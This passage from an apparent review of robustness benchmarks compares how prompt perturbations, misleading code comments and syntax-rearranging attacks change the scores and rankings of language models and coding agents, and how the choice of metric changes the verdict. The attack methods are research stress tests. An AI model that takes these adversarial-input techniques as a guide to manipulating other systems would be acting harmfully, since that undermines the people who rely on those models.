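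Perturbation reversed the order of Qwen and Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen scored 65.1% and Llama 53.8% on the original questions, but their averages after perturbation were 41.5% and 55.1%. The order also reversed within one model family on the multiple-choice tests. Qwen-8B normally beats Qwen-4B by 78.5% to 75.7%, but with quotation marks around the prompt it scored 62.0% and the smaller model 68.5%.

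Romanou and colleagues measured such reversals across six open-weight models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines. With examples, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.97.

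With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.94, and moving one model by three places gives 0.66. Most perturbations therefore cause a few small swaps, while changes to quotation marks and blank lines can move a model a long way. The headline finding that one perturbation alters the ranking in 63% of cases includes both small swaps and large moves, without distinguishing them. Several models start only two or three points apart, so small swaps happen easily.

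The two commercial models are hard to rank. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than GPT-5 to word errors (6.5 points against 9.3) and paraphrases (0.4 against 5.7), but more to padding (1.9 against 0.8), and the confidence intervals overlap in all three cases. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so these results don't measure its performance at full effort.

For coding agents, which model appears most robust also depends on the scaffold. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, a different model had the largest fall in performance in each of the four combinations of benchmark and scaffold. Some of that variation is noise, but the results give no basis for naming one of the four models the most robust coding agent.

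A ranking can also change with the task. Wu and colleagues tested six language models on finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ code with misleading edits. GPT-4o was the most robust, with an average accuracy change of −4.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with −19.1%. But when the researchers scrambled the structure of programs for the models to translate, Gemini was among the strongest.

The metric also helped GPT-4o rank first, because gains cancel losses in the average. Over the four attacks that Wu and colleagues compared by language, its accuracy fell 6.3% on C and rose 6.7% on C++. They attribute this partly to its low accuracy before one of the attacks. Robust Relative would have counted the gains as instability.

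### One set of attacks, several verdicts

The translation experiments in the same review show how much the choice of metric matters even when the attacks stay the same. Wu and colleagues took 200 examples from CodeRobustness, an older benchmark for translating between Java and C#, and ran its attacks on the six language models. They compared the results with published results for older models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

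These are the scores on BLEU, the measure of overlapping wording, before and after an attack that rearranges the program's syntax tree breadth-first:

| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older fine-tuned models, average | 79.0 | 13.3 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 8.9 | 69% |
| o3 | 16.8 | 9.0 | 47% |

The older models have the highest score of the three after the attack, but also the largest relative drop. Claude and o3 end up with almost the same score, yet o3 looks much more robust because it started lower. A low BLEU score doesn't mean that o3's translations were wrong.

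The older models looked more robust by BLEU under an attack on function signatures, losing 10% while the language models lost between 10% and 29%. Wu and colleagues then scored the language models' answers with CodeBLEU, which also compares syntax and data flow, and with a measure of matching characters. The language models looked more robust on both measures than on BLEU, especially under this attack.

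The review concludes that reasoning models such as o3 and Qwen3 resist structural attacks better. Their low starting scores may partly explain that result. On a second benchmark, CoTR, which runs the translated code on tests, o3 lost 10% to 12% and GPT-4o only 6%. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different attacks and datasets, but the metric also changed.

Even a test-based score can include failures that have little to do with understanding code. Qwen3's score fell 38% when translating from Python to Java, largely because it didn't return the bare static method that the test software required. Giving it examples reduced the problem.

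One of the CodeRobustness attacks also deletes part of the program. The original reference then no longer matches what the remaining code does, so a faithful translation of that code should score lower. This attack is therefore not a fair test of robustness under any metric.

### The suites side by side

| Suite or study | What it changes | How its builders checked validity | How it scores results | Main conclusion |
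|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode (Wang and colleagues) | Docstrings, function names, partial code | Human ratings of 150 pairs, similarity scores | Every variant must pass | Syntax changes hurt most |
| *NLPerturbator* (Chen and colleagues) | Task descriptions | Two researchers inspected and repaired the prompts | Average over variants and 15 answers | Small average falls, largest for questions |
| Multi-language study | ReCode's changes in three more languages | Two raters on 300 pairs, similarity scores | Five of five or three of five must pass, averaged over transformations | Wording matters at least as much as syntax, and size doesn't reliably help |
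| *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues) | Wording, padding and added text | Human and model judges, on multiple-choice tasks only | Average drops, shares of variance, rankings | Small changes reorder models |
| *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh and colleagues) | Programming puzzles, including their objectives | A model's scores, not used to reject variants | Accuracy for each kind of rewrite | Some rewrites cause large falls, partly because the tests no longer fit |
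| *CodeCrash* (Lam and colleagues) | Given code, with false comments and hints | Running each variant, checking false text by hand | Average accuracy in predicting outputs | Models trust misleading text, and reasoning helps only partly |
| CETBench (Oza and colleagues) | Pairs of programs | Tests for each problem | Accuracy on harmless and harmful edits | Small models miss harmful edits |
| *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud and colleagues) | Code in repositories | About 43,000 tests in three projects | 20 variants against 20 unchanged runs | An average fall of 2.2 points that varies with model and scaffold |
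| *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) | Issues, names, order and code in repositories | Rerunning the tests after changes to code or its order | Resolve rate on three altered versions | New names hurt more than rewritten code |
| Wu and colleagues, translation tests | Programs to translate | Reused the released variants of older benchmarks | Text similarity or tests, depending on the benchmark | The verdict depends on the metric and the attack |
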